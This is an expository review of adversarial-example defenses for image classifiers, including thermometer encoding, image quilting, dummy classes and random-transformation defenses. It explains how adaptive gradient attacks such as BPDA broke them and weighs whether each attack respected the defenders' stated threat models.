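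In their list of attack themes, Tramèr and colleagues draw one lesson from Mixup Inference, that an attack should target the whole defense, including preprocessing, whenever gradients can pass through it. They describe all thirteen defenses they broke as claiming white-box robustness. If Mixup Inference did claim this, their attack refutes the claim, but not if it claimed robustness only against attackers unaware of the mixing, because the attack differentiates through the mixing.

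Readers don't necessarily preserve that distinction. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared Mixup Inference's originally reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, 64.5% against ten-step PGD, with 65.1% for their own new defense. The 64.5% figure most likely came from the oblivious tests, but they still used it as a measure of robustness four years after a stronger attack had appeared.

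### Dummy classes that absorb standard attacks

The new defense had a related weakness. Wang and colleagues add a dummy label to the network for each real one. During training, a clean picture of a cat gets a target of 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while an adversarial picture of a cat gets 100% "dummy cat". After training, a step outside the network converts the output "dummy cat" back to "cat".

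They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard benchmark of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary adversarial training kept 46.74% accuracy, and adding dummy classes raised this to 58.61%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 82.92% to 88.81%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, argued that the standard attacks had the wrong objective, which was to raise any other label's logit above the true label's. Suppose the logits for an altered cat picture are 4 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 5 for "dog". The attack counts as a success because 6 is larger than 4, but the defense converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" and gives the right answer. The usual loss also steers attacks toward this outcome, because it mainly raises the logit of the strongest rival label, which training has made the dummy.

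DAWA counts an attack as successful only if some third label beats both partners. For a true label y among K real labels, the condition is

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over all other labels i of z_i < 0

In the example the left side is 6 − 5 = 1, so the attack continues. Its loss pushes down both partners, with weights α for the real label and 1 − α for the dummy, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

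With c = 2, close to the best value Yu and colleagues found for this model, α in the example is about 0.02. The attack therefore focuses almost entirely on lowering the score for "dummy cat", the label currently protecting the network.

At the same budget of 8/255, 100 steps of DAWA cut accuracy from 58.61% to 32.01%. A 1,000-step version that also tries targeted attacks cut it to 29.52%. DAWA lowered accuracy further within three steps than AutoAttack did in about 4,900. Ordinary adversarial training had kept 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the dummy classes appear to have made the network easier to attack.

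Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around the dummies by aiming at particular labels. They ran PGD with one randomly chosen target per image and found it weaker than the untargeted attack, leaving accuracy at about 70%. But robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted attack for each image, so a test with one random target is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who tries all nine targets.

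Their own appendix supports a better objection. In it, they claim robustness to white-box attackers who can see the weights and the doubled set of labels but do not know the conversion step. They point out that a defender could shuffle the dummies, so that an attacker would have to infer the pairs from repeated queries. DAWA uses the pairs directly, so it relies on information that the threat model, read literally, keeps secret.

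However, an attacker can easily recover the secret using only what the threat model allows. Training makes the network put about a quarter of its probability on the correct dummy label when given a clean image. An attacker with the weights can run a few ordinary cat pictures through the network and see which dummy label gets that probability. This takes hardly any computation and no access to the conversion step, so the attacker can work out the pairs and run DAWA within the stated limits. The exclusion therefore does not justify the 58.61% figure.

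## Thermometer encoding: attacks that approximate a missing gradient

The attack on LID was part of a larger study. Athalye and colleagues went through the defense papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and kept those that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box robustness. That gave them nine, counting LID. (Talk slides by Athalye and colleagues count 13 defense papers at the conference, so these exclusions leave one unexplained.)

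"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" promised to test each defense under the threat model in which its designers had called it secure. It used the designers' own datasets. On ImageNet, its attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. ImageNet has many closely related labels, so an error such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman isn't an interesting failure.

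Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defense's design. Gradients are "shattered" when an operation such as rounding makes them nonexistent or wrong, and "stochastic" when random draws change them from one run to the next. They vanish or explode when a very long computation makes them extremely small or large.

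| Defense | Problem with its gradients | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| LID | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Image transformations, including quilting | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
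| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The perturbation budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses. Cascade adversarial training, for example, was tested with an L∞ budget of 0.015, about half the 0.031 used for ordinary adversarial training. Both of these defenses train the network on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either.

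Athalye and colleagues counted six of the other seven defenses as completely broken, though PixelDefend still classified 9% of images correctly. A typical case is stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen neurons and which its designers had tested only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step, fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero, and cut accuracy to 0%.

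Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image that a generative network can produce, was the defense that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search for the nearest such image would return unchanged. But Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and altered these images enough to spoil the attack. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

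It is debatable whether every attack respected the defense's stated threat model, since the designers of image quilting had claimed robustness in a gray-box setting. The case of thermometer encoding is clearer, because its designers described their results as accuracy under white-box attack.

### How thermometer encoding works

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) proposed changing how a network receives each pixel. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model, many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who raises every number with a positive weight by 0.031, and lowers every number with a negative weight by the same amount, increases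 the output by about 9.5 (3,072 × 0.031 × 0.1).

Thermometer encoding replaces a pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones. Entry k in the list is

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A value of 0.68 has the same code, and 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The network has a separate weight for each level, so its response to brightness no longer has to follow a straight line.

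The encoding also leaves ordinary PGD without a gradient to follow. A tiny change to a pixel value almost always leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The gradient doesn't exist at the points where the code does change, because the code jumps there.

Buckman and colleagues knew this and built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which works on the encoded values. They also used it to generate examples for adversarial training. They reported that their method raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy "under the strongest known white-box attack" from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues also gave a figure of 50% for a different network, which used the encoding without adversarial training.

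Buckman and colleagues had another result that should have made them suspicious of the 79.16%. Their transfer attack, which used adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can always run a transfer attack too, so if the budgets were the same, robust accuracy was at most 67% and LS-PGA was not their strongest attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, single-step attacks beat iterative ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, allowing larger perturbations doesn't help the attacker, and even allowing unlimited perturbations doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

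### Using a substitute for the gradient

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It changes one part of an ordinary gradient attack:

1. Run the current image through the real defense and the network, and compute the loss.
2. Work backward through the network to find how the loss depends on the numbers that the defense passed to it.
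3. On reaching the part of the defense that has no usable gradient, use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly.
4. Change the image in the direction this gives, pull it back within ε if necessary, and return to step 1.

Many defenses clean an image x with a preprocessor g and pass the result to a classifier f. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so g(x) is close to x. The simplest substitute for g is therefore the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then uses the gradient of f at g(x) to approximate the gradient of the whole system at x.

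For example, suppose a preprocessor turns every pixel value above 0.5 into 1 and every other value into 0. One pixel has the value 0.48, and the classifier would mislabel the image if it received a 1 there. The attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.031. The true gradient is zero because the preprocessor returns 0 for 0.48 and all nearby values, so PGD does not change the pixel.

With BPDA, the attacker treats the preprocessor as the identity in step 3. Suppose the classifier's own gradient shows that the loss increases with its input. The attacker raises the pixel by 0.01 to 0.49, then to 0.50, and the real preprocessor still returns 0 both times. A third increase takes the pixel to 0.51, the preprocessor returns 1, and the classifier gives the wrong label. The total change of 0.03 is within the budget.

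With the identity function as the stand-in, the classifier's input should have risen by 0.01 at each step, but it rose by 0, 0 and then 1. These errors didn't matter because the attacker needed only the direction of the change.

If the pixel had started at 0.40, the attacker could have raised it only to 0.431. The real preprocessor would still have returned 0, and the attack would have failed, as it should. A stand-in can also point the wrong way, for example when the loss rises just above 0 but has fallen again at 1. The attacker then wastes steps and may miss an adversarial example that exists.

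### Whether the approximation is fair

BPDA replaces the defense's step function with a smooth approximation to guide the search for adversarial examples, but the attacker tests the resulting image on the real defense. If the image is within the budget and the real defense mislabels it, it is an adversarial example, however the attacker found it. A defender might object that BPDA attacks a different system, but that would be a good objection only if the attacker counted images that fooled the smooth version. Errors in the approximation can cause the attack to miss adversarial examples, which makes the defense look stronger than it is, but they can't make it look weaker.

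Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function for both the forward and backward passes, so the attack never ran the real component while searching. This version was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and didn't work at all against PixelDefend. The attack depends on running the real defense at every step to find out what the classifier receives.

For thermometer encoding, their stand-in was

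τ̂(x)_k = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

The formula they give for recovering the true encoding from the stand-in, τ(x)_k = floor(τ̂(x)_k), is wrong because it gives all zeros for every pixel. Since x is at most 1 and k/l is above 0, x − k/l never reaches 1, and every entry rounds down to 0. For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up gives the correct code, 1111110000, so "floor" is probably a slip for "ceiling".

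The slip makes no difference to the attack, which uses the real encoding in the forward pass and only the slope of τ̂ in the backward pass. But that slope can leave out entries the attacker can change, because it is 1 for levels below the pixel's value and 0 for levels above it. For example, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move a pixel from 0.68 to anywhere between 0.649 and 0.711, which can change only the entry for 0.7. The formula leaves out that entry and adds up the effects of six others that the attacker can't change. If Athalye and colleagues used the formula as printed, they broke the defense with a fairly crude approximation of the gradient.

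### What the attack refuted

On a network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training, LS-PGA had reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, so accuracy was not measurably better than that of an undefended network.

Athalye and colleagues first ran LS-PGA against thermometer encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy, the same as Buckman and colleagues. The match was a useful check on their own copy of the defense, which they attacked because complete code was not yet public. BPDA then cut accuracy to 30% at the same budget. This 30% is the figure to compare with the advertised 79.16%, because the 0% in Athalye and colleagues' summary table is for the encoding alone.

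Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% accuracy at this budget, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which came from LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack. The network learned to resist that attack but not a stronger one.

The 79.16% figure remains a valid measurement of accuracy under LS-PGA. But Buckman and colleagues also claimed that the encoding "significantly increases the robustness of the network to adversarial examples", and that claim does not hold on CIFAR-10 under the threat model they chose.

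A stronger objection is that BPDA requires knowledge of the defense, because the attacker has to run the encoding and choose a stand-in for it. A defender who claimed robustness only against attackers unaware of the encoding could fairly set the BPDA result aside, but Buckman and colleagues had claimed more than that. Even the narrower claim would not have supported the 79.16% figure, since the transfer attack that reduced accuracy to 67% used examples made on a network without the encoding.

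Buckman and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, though Athalye and colleagues thank one of them, Aurko Roy, for discussing the defense. The nearest thing to a response came about a month later in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), since Goodfellow had also co-authored the defense. Kannan and colleagues list thermometer encoding among earlier defenses and write that Athalye and colleagues "broke several defenses proposed for the white box setting", without saying which ones or objecting to the method. They built on adversarial training instead because it had withstood intense scrutiny.

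In June 2018, in a written summary of one of his lectures, Goodfellow said that many defenses seem to do well against several adaptive attacks and then fall to a later one, which usually means their success was an illusion. He thought such defenses were often still useful because breaking them leads to better attacks. He didn't name thermometer encoding, and his timeline of defenses skips from adversarial training in 2017 to adversarial logit pairing in 2018. His remarks look like acceptance, but he was only one of the four designers and was speaking in general terms.

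### When the stand-in is poor

The other serious objection to BPDA is that it can make a weak defense look strong. If the stand-in is a poor match for the function it replaces, the attacker changes the input in the wrong direction and the attack fails. Defenders who test their own work with BPDA have little reason to look for a better stand-in once the results look good.

Edward Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. BaRT applies a random selection of transformations, such as cropping, blurring and JPEG compression, to each image in random order. Because some of these have no usable gradient, they trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks as substitutes in BPDA. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses.

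Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, checked how good those stand-ins were. David Wagner had helped to invent BPDA. Raff and colleagues could not release their code or weights but helped with the details, and Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. They ran the same attack (40 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255, averaging over random draws) and varied only the source of the gradient. The rebuilt defense got about 88% of unaltered images right. Under attack it kept the following accuracy:

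| Source of the gradient | Nearly all BaRT transformations | Only those with usable gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trained stand-ins | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. The right-hand column is the cleaner test, because every transformation in it has an exact gradient that the attacker could have used. Using the stand-ins instead made the defense look 39 points more robust.

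Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each pixel in a stand-in's output can depend only on input pixels up to about 11 places away, while cropping an image 224 pixels wide can move its contents much further. Raff and colleagues' method also trains the stand-ins on unaltered images, but during an attack they receive images that other transformations have already changed. And the attacker has to work backward through several stand-ins in a row, so a single bad stand-in can ruin the result.

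None of this helps a defender whose defense BPDA has beaten. But a defender who reports that BPDA failed needs to show that the attack used a good stand-in. One simple check is to compare the attack with one that uses the identity function as its stand-in, which requires no training.

Exact gradients don't guarantee a good attack either. Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned their own random-transformation defense, using only transformations with usable gradients. Under a standard attack that averages gradients over random draws, the defense kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette. After they changed the loss and how the attack takes its steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%. The 25.24% accuracy for BaRT may therefore also be too high.

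A programming mistake can have the same effect as a poor approximation of the gradient. *Fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre* (Carlini, 2024) traced masked gradients in SABRE, a 2024 defense, to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%.

Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of such defenses use only transformations with usable gradients, so that others can test the defenses reliably. This is a lot to ask of a designer who thinks JPEG compression helps, since they would have to give it up. A designer who keeps it could also test the defense with attacks that need no gradients.

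### How designers test such defenses now

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) describes a more recent defense for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding and picks the label whose text has the most similar embedding. ATAC makes five altered copies of each image, one flipped and four rotated, and measures how each copy's embedding differs from the original's. The differences point in scattered directions on clean images but tend to line up on adversarial ones. If their alignment passes a threshold, ATAC shifts the original embedding along their average. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged. The threshold is a step, like the one in the rounding example, and has no useful gradient.

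ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy over 13 datasets against ten steps of ordinary PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 60.20%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and 80.94% can't be ATAC's robust accuracy.

Su and Balogh suspected that PGD pushes an image directly away from its true label, along a path that ATAC can reverse. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.36% to 88.74%. That budget is enough to turn every image gray, so accuracy should have dropped to the level of guessing. The results therefore showed two of the five signs of masked gradients. Aiming PGD at a particular wrong label brought the average down to 35.44%.

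They then wrote two adaptive attacks with full access to the defense, including the threshold. One, called Lure, makes the differences line up so that ATAC applies its correction, and looks for an image that is still misclassified afterward. The other, Avoid, tries to keep the differences scattered so that the correction never happens. On six datasets, accuracy fell from about 80% under ordinary PGD to about 8% under Lure and 25% under Avoid. (The averages printed in the paper are 76.67%, 7.21% and 24.25%, slightly lower than its individual results imply.)

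Su and Balogh therefore attacked their own defense, ATAC, by approximating its missing gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had to do with thermometer encoding, and published the result. They call the accuracy that remains under this attack "nontrivial robustness". It exceeds the 1% to 3% that a rival defense kept under attacks adapted to that defense, but it is close to the roughly 7.6% that the best adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP in their comparison kept under ordinary PGD on the same six datasets. The lead of nearly 50 points that they advertise over earlier methods comes from the ordinary PGD tests. ATAC's better-supported advantage is on clean images, where it is about 22 points more accurate than that fine-tuned model.

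They also count it as a benefit that the adaptive attacks take longer against ATAC, about 0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.15 or less against the rival. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018, writing that if two defenses are equally robust, the second does not become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds on it and one second on the first. Attacking 1,000 images at 0.65 seconds each takes about 11 minutes.

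## Image quilting: a gray-box claim and a white-box attack

Image quilting appeared at the same conference as thermometer encoding, and the same kind of attack broke both. But the main results for image quilting came from tests against attackers who didn't know it was in use, while the attack that broke it relied on full knowledge of the defense. Its designers also made several claims that went beyond those results, so whether the attack respected their threat model depends on which claim is being judged.

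### Rebuilding an image before classifying it

Guo and colleagues wanted to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reached the network. On ImageNet they tried three simple transformations (cropping and rescaling, keeping only 3 bits per colour value, and JPEG compression) and two more complex ones, total variation minimization and image quilting.

Total variation minimization discards a random half of the numbers in an image x and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture z that still roughly agrees with the rest. It looks for the z that minimizes

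‖K ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

K is 1 for the numbers it keeps and 0 for those it drops, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The printed formula swaps these two groups, which makes no difference when each is half of the image. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighboring pixels differ. For a single row of pixels, it is the sum of the differences between neighbors. Flattening a row of 0.50, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.52 cuts its total variation from 0.14 to zero. Blurring a sharp edge, from 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, leaves the total variation at 0.6. Minimizing total variation therefore tends to remove faint speckle, such as an attacker's perturbation, while keeping edges.

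Image quilting replaces every pixel of the input with pixels from clean training images. The defender first collects a million 5 × 5 pixel patches from those images. At each point on a grid over the input, the defense then finds the ten stored patches most similar to the input there, picks one at random, and pastes it in. Where patches overlap, it cuts them along the least visible seam.

The quilted image contains no pixels that the attacker altered, but the attacker can still influence which patches the defense picks. If part of the input image is almost equally close to two stored patches, a small change can make the defense pick a different one. This changes the network's input much more than the attacker changed the original image.

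Image quilting and total variation minimization both defeat an ordinary gradient attack. A tiny change to the input usually leaves quilting's nearest patches the same, so its gradient is mostly zero. Total variation minimization solves an optimization problem for every image. Both also draw random values each time they run.

An ordinary network does badly on quilted images even without an attack, so Guo and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 on quilted images. The retrained network classified about 70% of clean images correctly after quilting, compared with 76% for the original network without quilting.

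### What the attackers knew

Guo and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture and parameters but is "unaware of the defense strategy that is being used". This attacker is oblivious despite having the weights. Their black-box attacker has less access to the model. For the black-box tests, they made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on networks retrained for the defense, which is a transfer attack without queries.

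Their abstract reports that the best defense eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They used four attack methods: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, DeepFool (which repeatedly steps toward the nearest boundary between labels), and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They measured the size of the changes as

average over images of ‖x′ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

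For the headline result, this averaged about 0.08, or 8% of the image's length, so an individual image could change by more.

Quilting's accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker had access to. The first three rows below are Guo and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 with quilting. The last row is Athalye and colleagues' result on a different network for the strongest transformation, which they don't name.

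| Attacker | Average size of change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% |
| Transfers examples from an ordinary network | 0.06 | 64–66% |
| Has the retrained network, unaware of quilting | 0.06 | 31–40% |
| Has the network and knows the transformation | 0.01 | 0% |

Giving the attacker the retrained network cut accuracy by roughly half, before anyone had tried to get around the quilting itself.

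Even the gray-box figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy against gray-box attackers. With total variation minimization, accuracy was 48% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 45% under DeepFool, 41% under the iterative sign method and 31% under the single-step sign method. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 31%, and an attacker who tried all four attacks on each image and kept the best result might have lowered it further.

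Surprisingly, the crudest attack did best, probably because each attack targeted the network without its transformation. An iterative attack fits its changes closely to that network, and they may not survive the transformation. Guo and colleagues also left κ, the confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack, at 0. They scaled up the resulting changes to the size they wanted, but did not search for high-confidence examples. An attacker who knew nothing about quilting could have done such a search, and a higher κ was enough to defeat the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

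The black-box figure has a similar limit, because the 90% comes from transfer attacks alone and not from attackers who query the defended system.

### Sentences that promise more

The third of three aims that Guo and colleagues list in their introduction is that the defenses should still work when the attacker has information about the strategy. Just before this list, they criticize other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, because an attacker can change the attack to get around them. If they had claimed only the results above, an attack that used the transformation would not have refuted their claims.

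They also describe the ideal transformation as complex, impossible to differentiate and perhaps random. They write that such a transformation is difficult to attack "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and the transformation. In their discussion, they attribute these properties to total variation minimization and quilting. They say median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, is probably a weak defense because an attacker can run gradients through it. They add that quilting's seam-cutting step makes it hard to use a differentiable approximation, and that randomness forces the attacker to find one change that works on a range of possible images.

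These arguments all concern an attacker who is trying to defeat the transformation. The gray-box attacker doesn't know the transformation exists, so whether it is differentiable is irrelevant to that attacker. The gray-box tests measured how well each transformation happens to disrupt perturbations made for a network without one. They could not show that quilting resists an informed attacker, and median filtering might have passed them too.

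Guo and colleagues infer from the gray-box results that randomness is particularly important, since the randomized transformations did better than JPEG compression and bit reduction. That is a reasonable guess, but the methods also differ in many other ways, including how drastically they alter the image. Quilting's most impressive result, stopping 80–90% of the transfer attacks, also involved no random choice of patches, because Guo and colleagues had it always use the single nearest patch.

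"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" is more careful elsewhere. When comparing its defenses with a rival method, it states that they have the advantage of assuming the attacker does not know the transformation. It also leaves attacks designed to circumvent its transformations to future work.

One passage in Guo and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. Under a heading that begins "Gray Box", they test attackers who have the retrained networks but not the transformations, yet they conclude that cropping, total variation minimization and quilting are "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting". The code they released may explain this. Their program for generating adversarial images has two attack types, "blackbox" and "whitebox". The "whitebox" option requires the user to name a defense, then attacks the network trained for that defense without applying the transformation,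 which is the setting they call gray-box in the paper. Perhaps they first called these tests white-box and missed one sentence when they changed the label, though the code doesn't prove this.

### The attack and the size of its changes

Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access, including knowledge of the transformation. They first applied the transformations to the inputs of a different network, InceptionV3, and got results similar to the original ones, with the strongest defenses keeping over 60% accuracy at a normalized perturbation of 0.01.

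They then attacked each transformation separately:

- Cropping and rescaling has usable gradients, so they only had to average over random crops, using expectation over transformation (EOT).
- For JPEG compression and bit reduction they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), with the identity function in place of the missing gradient.
- For total variation minimization and quilting they combined the two methods.

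In a version of the paper on Carlini's website, Athalye and colleagues say they also used the identity function as the stand-in for quilting and total variation minimization. Guo and colleagues had expected the seam-cutting step in quilting to be hard to approximate. The attackers computed gradients as though quilting left the image unchanged, without approximating that step.

The attack reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0%. It also produced its target, a wrong label chosen at random, for every one of 1,000 ImageNet images. Guo and colleagues had considered only untargeted attacks, so this was more than the attackers needed to show.

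Athalye and colleagues give conflicting figures for the size of the changes. Their summary table lists a distortion of 0.005, measured as the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change to each number in the image). In the text, they give a root-mean-square change of 0.05, which they equate to a normalized change of 0.01.

A root-mean-square change of 0.05 can't produce a normalized change as small as 0.01. The normalized change is the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square value of the image. Pixel values never exceed 1, so the divisor is at most 1 and the normalized change is at least 0.05. The table's figure fits much better, since a change of 0.005 to an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 gives a normalized change of exactly 0.01.

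The 0.05 is therefore probably a misprint for 0.005. If it were correct, the normalized change for such an image would be 0.1, above Guo and colleagues' headline figure of 0.08, and they could have objected that the attack changed the images too much. At 0.005, the typical change is a little more than one brightness level out of 256, and the normalized change is 0.01. That also fits Athalye and colleagues' description of their budget as the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered.

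Guo and colleagues got their best black-box accuracy, about 71%, by averaging predictions from cropping, total variation minimization and quilting. Athalye and colleagues report no attack on this combination, but they cite earlier work showing that a combination of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. Since the strongest member had 0% accuracy at the smallest budget, there is little reason to expect much from the combination, but this is an inference.

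### Which claims the attack refuted

The accuracy figures for the four original attacks remain valid. They apply to attackers who don't know about the transformation, so the results of an attack that runs the transformation at every step can't contradict them. Athalye and colleagues reproduced some of the figures.

Athalye and colleagues' claim to have broken each defense within its original threat model is therefore wrong for the gray-box results. They also write that Guo and colleagues did not succeed in white-box attacks and attributed this to the attacker's lack of access to the random values. But Guo and colleagues reported no attack that took the transformation into account, and the remark about randomness that Athalye and colleagues quote is explicitly about gray-box results. Athalye and colleagues' own rule is that researchers who evaluate a defense under a different threat model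 should say so, to make clear that the evaluation does not violate the original claims.

The attack undermines the broader claims. A defense with 0% accuracy against an attacker who knows the transformation has not met the aim of remaining effective against attackers with information about the strategy. The prediction that such a transformation would be difficult to attack even when known is vaguer because it doesn't quantify "difficult". Once BPDA existed, the attack needed only the identity function and some averaging, with no model of quilting, though a defender could reply that someone first had to invent BPDA. The attack also refutes the sentence about the white-box setting if "white-box" has its usual meaning, but not if the word is a leftover label for the gray-box tests.

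So the attack was outside the threat model used for the headline figures but inside the one that Guo and colleagues had described in their introduction. They caused much of the confusion themselves. They wrote in the abstract that non-differentiable, random transformations make it "difficult for an adversary to circumvent the defenses", and a reader would hardly guess from this that nobody in the experiments had tried to.

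The gray-box attacker may also not have been worth defending against. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm. Knowing the training algorithm would reveal this defense, because the network was trained on quilted images. An attacker could steal the weights without learning that the network expects quilted input, but it is hard to see why a defender would count on that.

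### An attacker with partial knowledge

Athalye and colleagues write in a footnote, citing personal communication with Guo and colleagues, that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the exact quilting process. This footnote is the only trace of a reply from the defenders.

This threat model differs from the original gray-box one because the attacker now knows that the defender uses quilting, but perhaps not which patches are in the database. Keeping the patches secret is easier to defend than hiding the whole method. If the patches leaked, the defender could draw a million new ones, much as one replaces a leaked key, although the network might then need some retraining.

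It is unclear how much a secret patch database would help. Guo and colleagues released the quilting code, with the patch size and the number of patches as default settings, along with networks already trained on quilted images. An attacker could collect patches from ImageNet, build several databases, and look for a change that works on average across all of them. Using the identity function also requires no knowledge of the patches. Random patch selection already forces the attacker to handle many possible versions of each image, and the attack still worked. A secret database would add more variation of the same kind, so it would probably make the attack harder without stopping it. But neither side reported an experiment, and the footnote's only claim is that the defense "may be stronger".

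Later writers mostly dropped these distinctions. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation Invariant Attacks* (2019) lists image transformation as one kind of defense, and states that defenses without a mathematical proof resist common attacks by obfuscating gradients, which new attacks can easily circumvent. This is a fair warning to anyone choosing a defense, but it describes the gray-box tests poorly, because the attacks in those tests never used the transformation's gradients.

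### SHIELD: the same defense under several threat models

Nilaksh Das and colleagues, who presented the JPEG-based defense SHIELD in 2018, handled the same problem better, though somewhat late. SHIELD compresses different blocks of an image at randomly chosen quality levels and passes the result to several networks retrained on compressed images, which vote on the label. They reported that it eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of gray-box attacks. As with quilting, the gray-box attacker did not take the defense into account.

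A year later Cory Cornelius, with Das and other members of the original team, published *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019). They increased the attacker's knowledge in steps, from the original gray-box setting to full knowledge of the compression, the voting and the weights of every network. With full knowledge, a targeted projected gradient descent (PGD) attack produced the attacker's chosen label 64.3% of the time. When they trained the networks from scratch instead of retraining existing ones, the success rate fell to 48.9%. The retrained networks were more alike, which made it easier to find one change that fooled them all.

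These rates count only images that received the attacker's chosen label, so SHIELD may have misclassified a larger share. They also can't be compared directly with the 98%, because the attacks and the measure of success both changed. The new results don't contradict the original gray-box figure, which applies to uninformed attackers, and they show what to expect from informed ones. The defenders had named each threat model and reported a result for it, so nobody had to argue over whether the stronger attack was allowed.

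## Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser: white-box attacks on defenses tested without them

Two defenses at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference, also clean an image before classifying it. Their designers reported good results against "white-box" attacks, meaning that the attacker had the classifier's weights. These attacks did not account for the cleaning step, much like the gray-box attacks on image quilting.

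### Moving a few pixels

Classifiers are usually robust to random noise. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, found that adding a little noise to an adversarial image often restores the correct label. Their defense picks a pixel at random and replaces its value with that of another pixel from a small square around it. It does this to about 0.1% of the pixels, or roughly 90 in a 299 × 299 image.

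The defense prefers pixels outside the main object, because attacks tend to spread their changes over the whole image while the classifier relies mostly on the object. To locate the object it uses activation maps, which show the regions that support each label. An attack may have changed the top label, so the defense combines the maps M₁, …, M₅ of the five most likely labels:

M = Σ M_i / 2^i

The top label's map gets a weight of one half, the next a quarter, and so on. Finally, a wavelet filter splits the image into patterns of different sizes, shrinks the weak ones and puts the image back together.

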